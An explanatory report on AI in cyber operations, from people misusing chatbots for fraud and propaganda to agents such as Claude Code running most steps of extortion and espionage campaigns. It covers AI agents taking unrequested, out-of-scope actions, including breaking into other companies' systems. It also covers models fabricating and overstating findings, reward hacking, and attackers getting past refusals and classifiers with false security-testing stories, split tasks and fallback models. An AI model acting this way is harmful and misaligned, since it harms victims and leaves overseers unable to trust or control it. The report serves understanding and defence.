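# From human misuse of AI to AI agents acting without adequate supervision in cyber and software operations

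## What it means for an AI agent to act without adequate supervision

In computer security, a person can use AI to attack someone, or an AI system can do damage that nobody asked for. In the first case, a person might have a chatbot write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password. The chatbot writes the text, but the person picks the victim, sends the message and uses the password. In the second case, a company might set an AI model a task and the model, partway through, might enter another company's servers without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

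In a threat model, security specialists state who or what might cause harm, by what means, and which defences they assume will hold. For years the attacker in most threat models about AI was a person. Deliberately using an AI system to cause harm is called misuse, and developers try to prevent it by training models to refuse and by closing abusers' accounts. Those defences help little when an AI system working for an honest customer, or for the developer, causes harm that nobody asked for. Newer threat models therefore count the AI system among the possible attackers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research where effort would be most useful. Threat modelling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors disclose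 that they work for firms selling related services.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to take many steps towards a goal. The model by itself only produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools, and the code that connects them to the model, "scaffolding". The report is a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

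Suppose a user writes, "Find out why the website is slow and fix it." The scaffolding passes that request to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the busiest programs on the server. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command based on that result. This loop continues until the model writes that the job is finished or something stops it.

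A person usually has to act on a chatbot's output before it has any effect. *Agent Security RFI* points out that a human has to copy and paste one chatbot's output into another, whereas agents can pass output to one another directly. Users also tend to give an agent a goal without specifying how to achieve it. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, includes this discretion in its definition, in which the scaffolding gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

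How much that discretion matters depends on what the agent can reach, which often depends on its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a user or program may enter a system). An agent with the right credentials can delete a customer database as easily as it can list files. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances, meaning what its surroundings make possible, from its permissions, meaning what someone has authorised it to do. An agent whose affordances are wider than its permissions can take an out-of-scope action, meaning one outside what the people who set its task permitted or intended.

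The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. These included an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project and a campaign to manipulate a project maintainer into approving a change. No agent had to break out of anything to do this. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, attributes the actions to the agents being able to do more than they were authorized to do.

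### Four arrangements of people and agents

Cases differ in who wanted the harm and in who chose the steps that led to it. Four arrangements are worth keeping apart, each with an invented example:

1. **Aided attack:** a person uses AI as an aid. A fraudster has a chatbot translate a fake invoice into Danish and then sends it out.
2. **Delegated attack:** a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. A criminal tells an agent to steal the guest records of a hotel chain and goes to bed.
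3. **Hijacking:** an outsider takes over someone else's agent. A lawyer's agent opens a document in which a stranger has hidden an order to forward the client files.
4. **Unrequested action:** an agent does what nobody asked. An agent with orders to speed up a sales report finds a colleague's password in an old file and logs in to the payroll server with it.

Each case in later sections fits one of these arrangements or falls between two. For instance, the criminal's agent might attack a booking company that the criminal never mentioned, which makes the theft partly delegated and partly unrequested. The lawyer's agent acts out of scope from the lawyer's point of view, although someone ordered its actions.

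Official documents make similar distinctions. NIST lists attacks on a model through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and models that do harm although nobody has tampered with them. Its request excludes the use of agents for cyberattacks. Hijacking a model through hostile data is the easiest of these to reproduce on purpose. NIST staff tested prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads. In one test, they tried to make an agent email everyone its user had a meeting with and include a link that an attacker could control. The agent frequently complied with this and two other new kinds of attack.

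In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) identify the threat actor by whether a person directed the AI. If a person directs the AI to do harm, that person is the threat actor and the AI is a tool, but if the AI acts outside human direction, the AI itself is the threat actor, to the extent that the term applies. Investigators are used to asking who profits from a break-in, but there may be no beneficiary when nobody requested the action.

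### Four forms of supervision

Supervision is the ability of people, or of systems answerable to them, to know what an agent is doing and to stop or correct it in time. It matters who has this ability. A criminal who uses an agent to rob a hotel chain may supervise it very well, but the hotels and the company that runs the model are the ones with a reason to stop it, and neither of them set the task. When an agent is hijacked or takes an action nobody requested, the person who set the task is the one who has failed to supervise it adequately.

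The four main forms of supervision are approval before an action, monitoring during it, review afterwards, and containment throughout. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* has headings for practices similar to all four, including approval, automatic monitoring, the legibility of an agent's activity, and the ability to interrupt it.

When an agent needs approval to run a command, the user sees a permission prompt, and the command runs only if the user agrees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. It is also uncomfortable for users to judge each step as an expert would when they want the job finished. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent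 will follow its plan.

During monitoring, a person or a second AI model watches the commands an agent runs, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out, ready to stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) holds that people must be able to watch agents in real time and override them, but doubts that this is practical when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents. Monitoring is also useless without the authority to intervene. For example, a night-shift engineer who notices a strange connection but needs a manager's consent to halt the job can't act on what they see until the manager agrees.

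Reviewing an agent's work afterward depends on records of what it did. These records are long, dense and spread across components that can change or disappear, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool, may be impossible to answer in practice. The agent may also conceal a failure in its own account of what it did. Even with good records, review happens after the agent has acted, when a company can still restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back a leaked customer list.

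Containment restricts what an agent can do without relying on anyone to watch it. It usually takes the form of a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep whatever runs inside from affecting systems outside. Withholding credentials is another form. Either fails if someone leaves a network route open or a working password in a file. A sandbox can also fail through a zero-day, a software flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker knows about it and can repair it. In the British exercise, the sandbox worked as designed, but the agents did harm through the internet access they had. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer of 2026, while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. On this view, containment needs to be backed by monitoring, because companies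 cannot contain activity they are unable to detect.

Safety engineers have a more general way to find where supervision fails. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats the supervisor as a controller and distinguishes four failures. First, the supervisor may have good information but decide wrongly, as when a user reads a prompt carefully and still approves a bad command. Second, the information may be false or late, as when an alert arrives after the data is gone. Third, a correct order to stop may never reach the agent. Fourth, the order may arrive but have no effect. Better dashboards help with late information, but not with stop orders that never reach the agent.

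Supervision can also weaken because an agent works well. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and found that operators of useful agents review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to hand over. This finding is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits a broader observation about automation. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work to point out that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

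### Malice, accident and loss of control

Malice and accident describe whether anyone intended the harm. Loss of control concerns whether people can still stop the system and put things right, so it can occur with either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios as ranging from accidental to intentional. An agent that wipes a folder by mistake but stops when its user tells it to has caused an accident with very little loss of control.

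An agent can do something nobody asked for without wanting anything for itself. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the phrase "going rogue" for this reason. Developers train agents to persist through difficult tasks and then leave them free to choose a course of action, a freedom that Singh and Samir Passi call "delegated discretion". The payroll example fits this account, since the user wanted a faster report and the agent chose a way to produce it that nobody had thought to rule out. Singh also objects that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from the company that created the conditions for their behavior.

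The same result can also occur when the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the intended one and the model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both problems are forms of misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend. Stix and colleagues add malfunctions, which they expect would still occur occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment.

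None of this proves that models never pursue aims of their own, and a single action seldom shows whether one is doing so. An agent that takes a password to finish a report may type the same command as one that takes it to avoid being shut down. The remedy depends on the cause, though. If the agent's permissions were too broad, narrowing them should largely fix the problem, but a system working against its supervisors would look for ways around the new limits.

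Some definitions of loss of control are much broader than others. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Stix and colleagues quote it, describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They point out that even a model that cheats on a test could meet this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much narrower one, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* focuses on whether the operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes, and grades the warning signs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (corrective measures no longer work).

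Several authors classify loss-of-control events by whether people can contain them. Stix and colleagues call harm that is fairly easy to contain a Deviation. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and Strict loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. They cap Deviation at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. They searched 130 works to draw the scale and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They also used that one estimate for both how severe an event was and how hard it was to interrupt, so their chart cannot distinguish a severe event that ends quickly from a minor one that nobody can stop.

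Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers only catastrophes and divides them into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. He splits the costly group into accidental and adversarial cases because they call for different responses. Automatic cut-offs, like trading halts on a stock exchange, suit a runaway interaction between systems. For a system that adapts to each countermeasure, he proposes measures that escalate step by step. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the idea, arguing that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it.

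These choices determine how to classify the events of 2026. Observers told Booth that the July intrusion was the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. That description fits the European wording, but probably not that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the intrusion's immediate consequences were limited. In February 2026 that report had found only rudimentary control-undermining behaviour, mostly in laboratory settings. In the summer's intrusions, such behaviour reached other companies' real systems. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) counts breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as things AI agents have now done. He still classes full escape and infiltrating an organisation from within as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

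## Fraud, influence operations and early hacking by people using AI

In the older threat model, the attacker is always a person, and AI makes that person's attacks faster, cheaper or more convincing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes this model at length. It covers only cases in which a person or organisation uses an AI system, or compromises someone else's, to undermine the security of others. It excludes unintended harm, which it leaves to the separate field of AI safety.

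### What researchers expected in 2018

In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same message to thousands of people and makes money even if nearly all of them ignore it. Spear phishing, which tailors each message to its reader, works better but takes skilled labour, because someone has to pick a victim worth the effort, study the victim's friends and colleagues, and write a message that one of them might send. Attackers therefore had to choose between many weak attacks and a few strong ones.

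Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease that trade-off by doing some of the research and writing. More people could then carry out such attacks, because the attacks would cost less and would not require speaking the victim's language. Existing attackers could work on a larger scale, pursue people who had not been worth the effort before, and choose targets more precisely, for instance by wealth or political affiliation. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to trace, and thought anonymity and distance from the victim might make some people more willing to attack.

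The forecast assumed that nobody developed adequate defences. This makes it hard to refute, because if few such attacks occurred, good defences could be the reason. The forecast also covered automated hacking, including software that might choose its targets and respond to a defender's moves without help, though a criminal had still made the decision to attack someone.

### What state hackers did with chatbots in 2024

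Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, both published on 14 February 2024, provided early evidence of real attackers using AI. The two companies had traced accounts on OpenAI's services to five hacking groups linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China.

Most of the groups' requests were mundane. A Russian military intelligence group asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, and for help with basic scripts. A North Korean group looked for think tanks and experts who study North Korea, then drafted text that was probably meant for spear-phishing emails to them. An Iranian group generated several phishing emails, including one that posed as a message from an international development agency and another that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built.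 One Chinese group used the chatbot to translate technical papers and look up intelligence agencies and public figures. When that group asked for code that could be used maliciously, the model declined.

In early 2024, Microsoft had not yet seen any particularly novel attack that relied on AI. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking, which matched earlier tests of GPT-4 by outside experts. Neither judgement still holds. By 2025, attackers were running extortion and espionage campaigns through coding agents.

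The North Korean and Iranian requests fit the 2018 forecast about language and targeting. They provide little evidence about scale, because neither company reported how many messages the groups sent or how many people the messages deceived.

### How North Korean operatives got and kept remote jobs

Since before AI chatbots were available, North Korea has placed workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities, so that their salaries reach the government despite international sanctions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how operatives used the company's Claude models at four stages of the scheme.

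First, the operative invents an applicant by choosing a name, a country and a career, and Claude fills in the work history, the portfolio of past projects and the cultural references. In one of the simulated prompts Anthropic wrote to illustrate the exchanges, the operative asks whether a university in Manchester teaches computer science, and the next prompt includes a master's degree from there. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) adds that operatives used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents.

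Second, the operative applies and interviews for jobs. Claude tailors the résumé to each advertisement, rehearses answers and helps during coding tests. The operative still has to speak in the interviews, and according to Microsoft, some used voice-changing software to hide their accents.

Most of the AI use is in the third stage, keeping the job. Anthropic found about 80% of the activity consistent with active employment. Claude writes and debugs code, explains what colleagues mean and drafts replies to them, while the operative passes the work on and answers reviewers' comments. By task, 61% of the activity was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers and databases.

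Fourth, the employer pays. Anthropic cites an FBI figure that puts the whole scheme's income at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The figure does not separate out what AI added.

Earlier operatives trained for years at elite North Korean universities, which limited how many the government could send. Anthropic argues that AI removed this limit. By its account, the new operatives could not write basic code or professional English without help. The conversations make this plausible, but they show only what people asked for help with, and someone who can write a routine email may still prefer to have Claude do it. Anthropic also had no comparison with operatives who worked without AI, so how much AI helped is unknown.

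Very little in these conversations looks like a crime. Microsoft gives the example of a worker who asks for help responding to an email, as many honest employees do every day. The request is fraudulent because of who is making it, and a model can't detect that from the email alone. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and intelligence that other organisations shared privately.

### An influence operation run by an advertising agency

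An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine, including one that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

People at the agency built about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms but all ran on the same hidden infrastructure. They registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. They paired the sites with accounts on X and created more than 250 other accounts to comment on and spread the articles. They also decided which countries to address and which side to take, which varied, apparently depending on who was paying.

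The agency's software sent Claude prompts for articles, specifying a fixed layout, an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the same site, which help a site rank higher in search results. Claude either wrote a story from scratch or rewrote a real journalist's story with a political slant. Sometimes it gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The agency published the results under the names of invented reporters. On 11 September 2025, several sites ran almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, which investigators took as a sign that the outlets were not independent.

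The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages through a single Claude account. This strongly supports the 2018 forecast about cost and scale, but gives much weaker support to the forecast that attacks would become more effective. Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories on a scale of public reach. Anthropic says it stepped in before the network could build an audience, so early disruption may explain part of the failure. Among all nine operations, however, the widest genuine reach came when state broadcasters carried the material.

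An operator in Bangladesh automated more of the work with two programs. The first requested fabricated political news from Claude in batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image descriptions. About 100 batches are known. The second scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube a month ahead. The operator chose which party to promote and which audience to deceive, rural supporters with limited literacy, but had little to do from day to day. The operation therefore falls between an attack aided by AI and one delegated to it.

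### Misuse in 2026 and what companies can see of it

Fraud of this kind has grown more elaborate as models have improved. The same Anthropic report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps promising human company. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 Claude personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also recruited real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls, and mixed their profiles with the fake ones, with about one real profile for every three fake ones.

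In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations, one from Iran and one from Russia. The Iranian network used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian operation used ChatGPT as one tool, but still depended on deceiving the employees of a fake research centre it ran in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for and produced much of the centre's published research themselves.

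Microsoft and Anthropic give different accounts of how much attackers still do themselves. In March 2026, Microsoft found that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people controlled the goals, the targets and the decision to strike. In September, Anthropic wrote that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its report. The six-month gap may explain some of the difference, but the choice of cases probably explains more, since Anthropic picked its most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

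Neither company can say how common misuse is overall, because each reports only what it has detected, and a developer mainly sees activity on its own service. Anthropic can see someone plan a campaign and write the material, but once the operation goes live it relies on public sources and other companies' data. The Bangladeshi operator's image descriptions probably went to another company's model, where Anthropic could not track them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts how, in August 2026, some AI-written social media posts led investigators to a far larger effort, a supposed expert community in Israel with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia.

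Developers are also more likely to detect careless users. Three Iranian propaganda teams tried to conceal themselves with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. A more discreet team might have escaped notice, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer will not appear in a developer's account records. The reports are good evidence that these kinds of misuse happen, but a rising number of cases could reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

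### Defences that look for a malicious user

AI companies responded to this threat model with four main defences. The first is refusal, which they train into their models. It works best when the request is openly harmful. When an Iranian developer of spyware made ten such requests, Claude refused nine, according to Anthropic. It refused less consistently when the developer split the work into small tasks that each looked like ordinary web development. The dating apps gave Claude little reason to refuse, because their instructions read like those of a normal role-playing service. In a few of the sampled conversations, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but carried on in character.

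A classifier is a separate automated screen that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. After the extortion campaign of 2025, Anthropic (2025) built one for that kind of activity. Classifiers can stop requests that the model might have answered, but a blocked user can switch to another model. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The requests came through a platform that resold access to AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

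Anthropic also banned the platform's accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Bans work better when a company recognises the user early. In October 2024 a North Korean group that spreads malware through fake job interviews opened four accounts with Anthropic, using internet addresses and domains that researchers had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic reported in 2025 that automated checks banned two of the accounts before the group entered a prompt, and that the group abandoned the other two.

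When an AI company bans a user, its threat reports and the technical clues it shares privately help other companies act against the same user. In 2024 Microsoft committed to notifying other AI providers when it saw a known attacker using their services. A tip from OpenAI later led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50 and make them look spontaneous.

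These defences all rely on there being a malicious user to detect. There is none in the payroll example, where an agent told to speed up a sales report logs in to a server with a colleague's password.

The user's request contains nothing the model should refuse. A classifier that looks for phishing emails or malware would find only a sales report and a successful login. If the AI company banned the user, it would lose an honest customer, and the same model might do the same thing for the next one. The company also has no criminal's aliases or internet addresses that it could share with its competitors.

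Refusals and classifiers could still help if developers applied them to the agent's actions instead of the user's intentions. A model can learn not to use any password that its user did not give it, and a classifier can check each command before it runs. In both cases, the right decision would depend on whether the user's employer had authorised the login. The AI company often lacks this information, because the employer decides who may use which server.

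## Hacking campaigns in which AI carried out most of the steps

In most of the fraud and propaganda cases, a model produced text or code and a person decided what to do with it. During 2025, some attackers began using AI agents to carry out break-ins. These campaigns differ mainly in which decisions the attackers still made themselves.

### A criminal who let Claude set the ransom

A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in about a month. According to Anthropic, the targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions.

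The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing and a list of preferred methods. Claude looked for weak points of entry, helped the criminal get in, collected credentials and copied files. The criminal then threatened to publish the files unless the victim paid. Anthropic found that Claude chose which data to take and studied the stolen financial records to work out a suitable ransom. Claude also wrote the ransom notes, in which the amounts ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

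Anthropic later wrote that people were still very much directing this operation. Both accounts can be true, because someone can direct an agent closely and still let it make a decision that matters a great deal to the victim, such as how much ransom to demand.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account.

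The group had built a program that ran several copies of Claude Code at once. It divided an attack into small tasks, passed them to the copies, tracked the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source tools for testing network security. It lacked the context that would have revealed an attack, because each task looked legitimate by itself and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

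Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and gave Claude the cover story |
| 2. Surveying the target | Mapped systems and services, for several targets at once | Reviewed the findings and decided whether to go on |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the break-in |
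| 4. Spreading through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence | Approved the final selection of data to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

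Two examples show how Claude and people divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Before that person reviewed anything, Claude had created a hidden account for getting back in and downloaded the results. The person approved only the final choice of what to take, which was too late to prevent much of the harm.

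Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. It said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but did not name them or give an exact number. Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The think tank IAPS notes in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that it is unknown how much damage the group did.

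### What the 80–90% estimate measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tactical work", based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any person could have worked. (Anthropic first published this as thousands of requests per second and corrected it a day later.) Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out as text, so Anthropic concluded that it was analysing stolen material itself rather than explaining things for a person to act on.

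This is good evidence that nobody was approving each command, but weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because Anthropic did not publish what it counted as a unit of work. In the full report, the figure is a share of tactical work, but in a shorter summary it is a share of "the campaign", which would also include choosing the targets and building the framework.

In the two worked examples, people account for between 1% and 14% of the time spent, so Claude's share measured by time was even higher than Anthropic's estimate. These figures exclude the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that this was the hardest part of the whole system and took intensive human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

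None of these figures measures the share of decisions that the AI made. An agent that runs 900 scans and then asks a person whether to break in has taken more than 99% of the steps, but the person has decided whether there will be a break-in. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target campaign in GTG-1002. These covered whom to attack, whether to break in, whether to use the stolen credentials and what to keep. A refusal at any of these points would have prevented many of Claude's later steps.

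Counting only those approvals would understate Claude's part, because it also decided which weaknesses to pursue, where to try each credential and which documents looked valuable. A person who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of work also depends heavily on the agent's summary of it. Anthropic did not report how often the operators refused a proposal or sent the work back, so it is hard to tell how much judgement they exercised.

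Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to validate every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein said that Claude did not move from surveying a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the survey. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which is probably the most useful description of what the AI added. A small number of people could attack many more targets, but they still had to supervise the work.

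Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggests that the errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. The targets' defences could also explain it. Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations.

### What outside experts doubted

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise (traces such as the internet addresses and tools the attacker used), which other organisations can search for in their own systems. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic published no indicators, so defenders could not use its report to check whether the group had attacked them too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already knew how to detect them.

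Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those partners protect themselves but does not let anyone else test Anthropic's account. Publishing the indicators would still not have shown how autonomously the AI acted, because an internet address does not show whether a person or an agent sent a command.

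Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for evidence on that question. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. She suggested that Anthropic publish prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, readers have only Anthropic's word for the 80–90% figure. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry for the campaign, but it is not independent confirmation because nearly every line cites Anthropic's own report.

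Other critics doubted that the attack could have worked as Anthropic described. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic's 90% figure is a share of the work, which can include failed attempts, but Tentler took it to mean how often the model gave the attackers what they wanted. Anthropic also reported that the model was unreliable. Some researchers suspected that Anthropic was marketing its models. The company has a commercial interest in making them look capable, and it used the report to recommend AI to defenders, although it also had to admit that attackers had tricked Claude.

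Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer watches for abuse, and wondered whether they wanted to be seen. As evidence of Chinese involvement, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited Chinese intelligence, working hours of nine to six and a pause during a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

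The doubts about feasibility look much weaker now, because by the autumn of 2026 British and American agencies and Amazon had all described attackers using agents in much the same way. Easterly's questions about this particular campaign remain open.

### How banned accounts used Claude over a year

GTG-1002 was far from typical of its time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

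Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to others inside a breached network. But over the year, the work shifted towards live operations. Observations of phishing fell by 8.6% and of tool development by 12%, while searches for user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9%.

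Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for how threatening the attacker was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

That increase is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. They also chose accounts they had enough detail about, so the 832 are not a random sample of Anthropic's banned users, let alone of hackers. The score adds its components rather than multiplying them, so someone who wrote working malware but never used it can still receive a substantial score. The score therefore measures how worried a defender should be, and does not directly measure success or autonomy.

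GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework, which let Claude link the techniques into one continuous attack. If they are right, a defender who counts techniques will miss the most dangerous groups. However, the score also accounts for harm, and this group had broken into government systems.

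More skilled attackers may also avoid Anthropic's models and so stay out of its data, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Victims also have trouble counting AI-assisted attacks. The security company Sophos warns in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI assistance often leaves no visible trace in the data investigators collect, and that such attacks are probably more common than any security firm can prove.

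### A Russian-aligned campaign in 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an espionage campaign, GTG-20006, that resembles the work of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. The attackers mainly targeted Ukrainian and European government bodies, embassies and defence companies, and were particularly interested in drones. They copied mail from at least eight organisations, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

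GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from research on its targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Attackers have to change their malware when security companies learn to recognise it, which used to take up a good deal of their time. GTG-20006 automated this work by having agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, modify it until they no longer did. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this shifts the burden back to defenders, who may be unable to produce new detections as fast as agents can get around them. It does not report how long each round of checking and modification took.

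People still chose each target, directed the agents' movements through victims' networks, and refined the instructions behind the automated workflows. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved, but they continued thefts that people had already started. The arrangement is more autonomous than GTG-1002 in some of its routine work, but not in the choice of victims.

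Press coverage made the campaign sound somewhat more successful than Anthropic did. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as hitting more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure covers organisations that the group targeted in planning, reconnaissance or live operations, so the group may not have broken into all of them.

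Other groups in the same report gave their agents more control. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, ran agents that found and exploited weaknesses in live systems in a single run, without human supervision. In GTG-1002, a person had approved each break-in before the AI exploited the weaknesses it had found. Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that agents did nearly all of the work.

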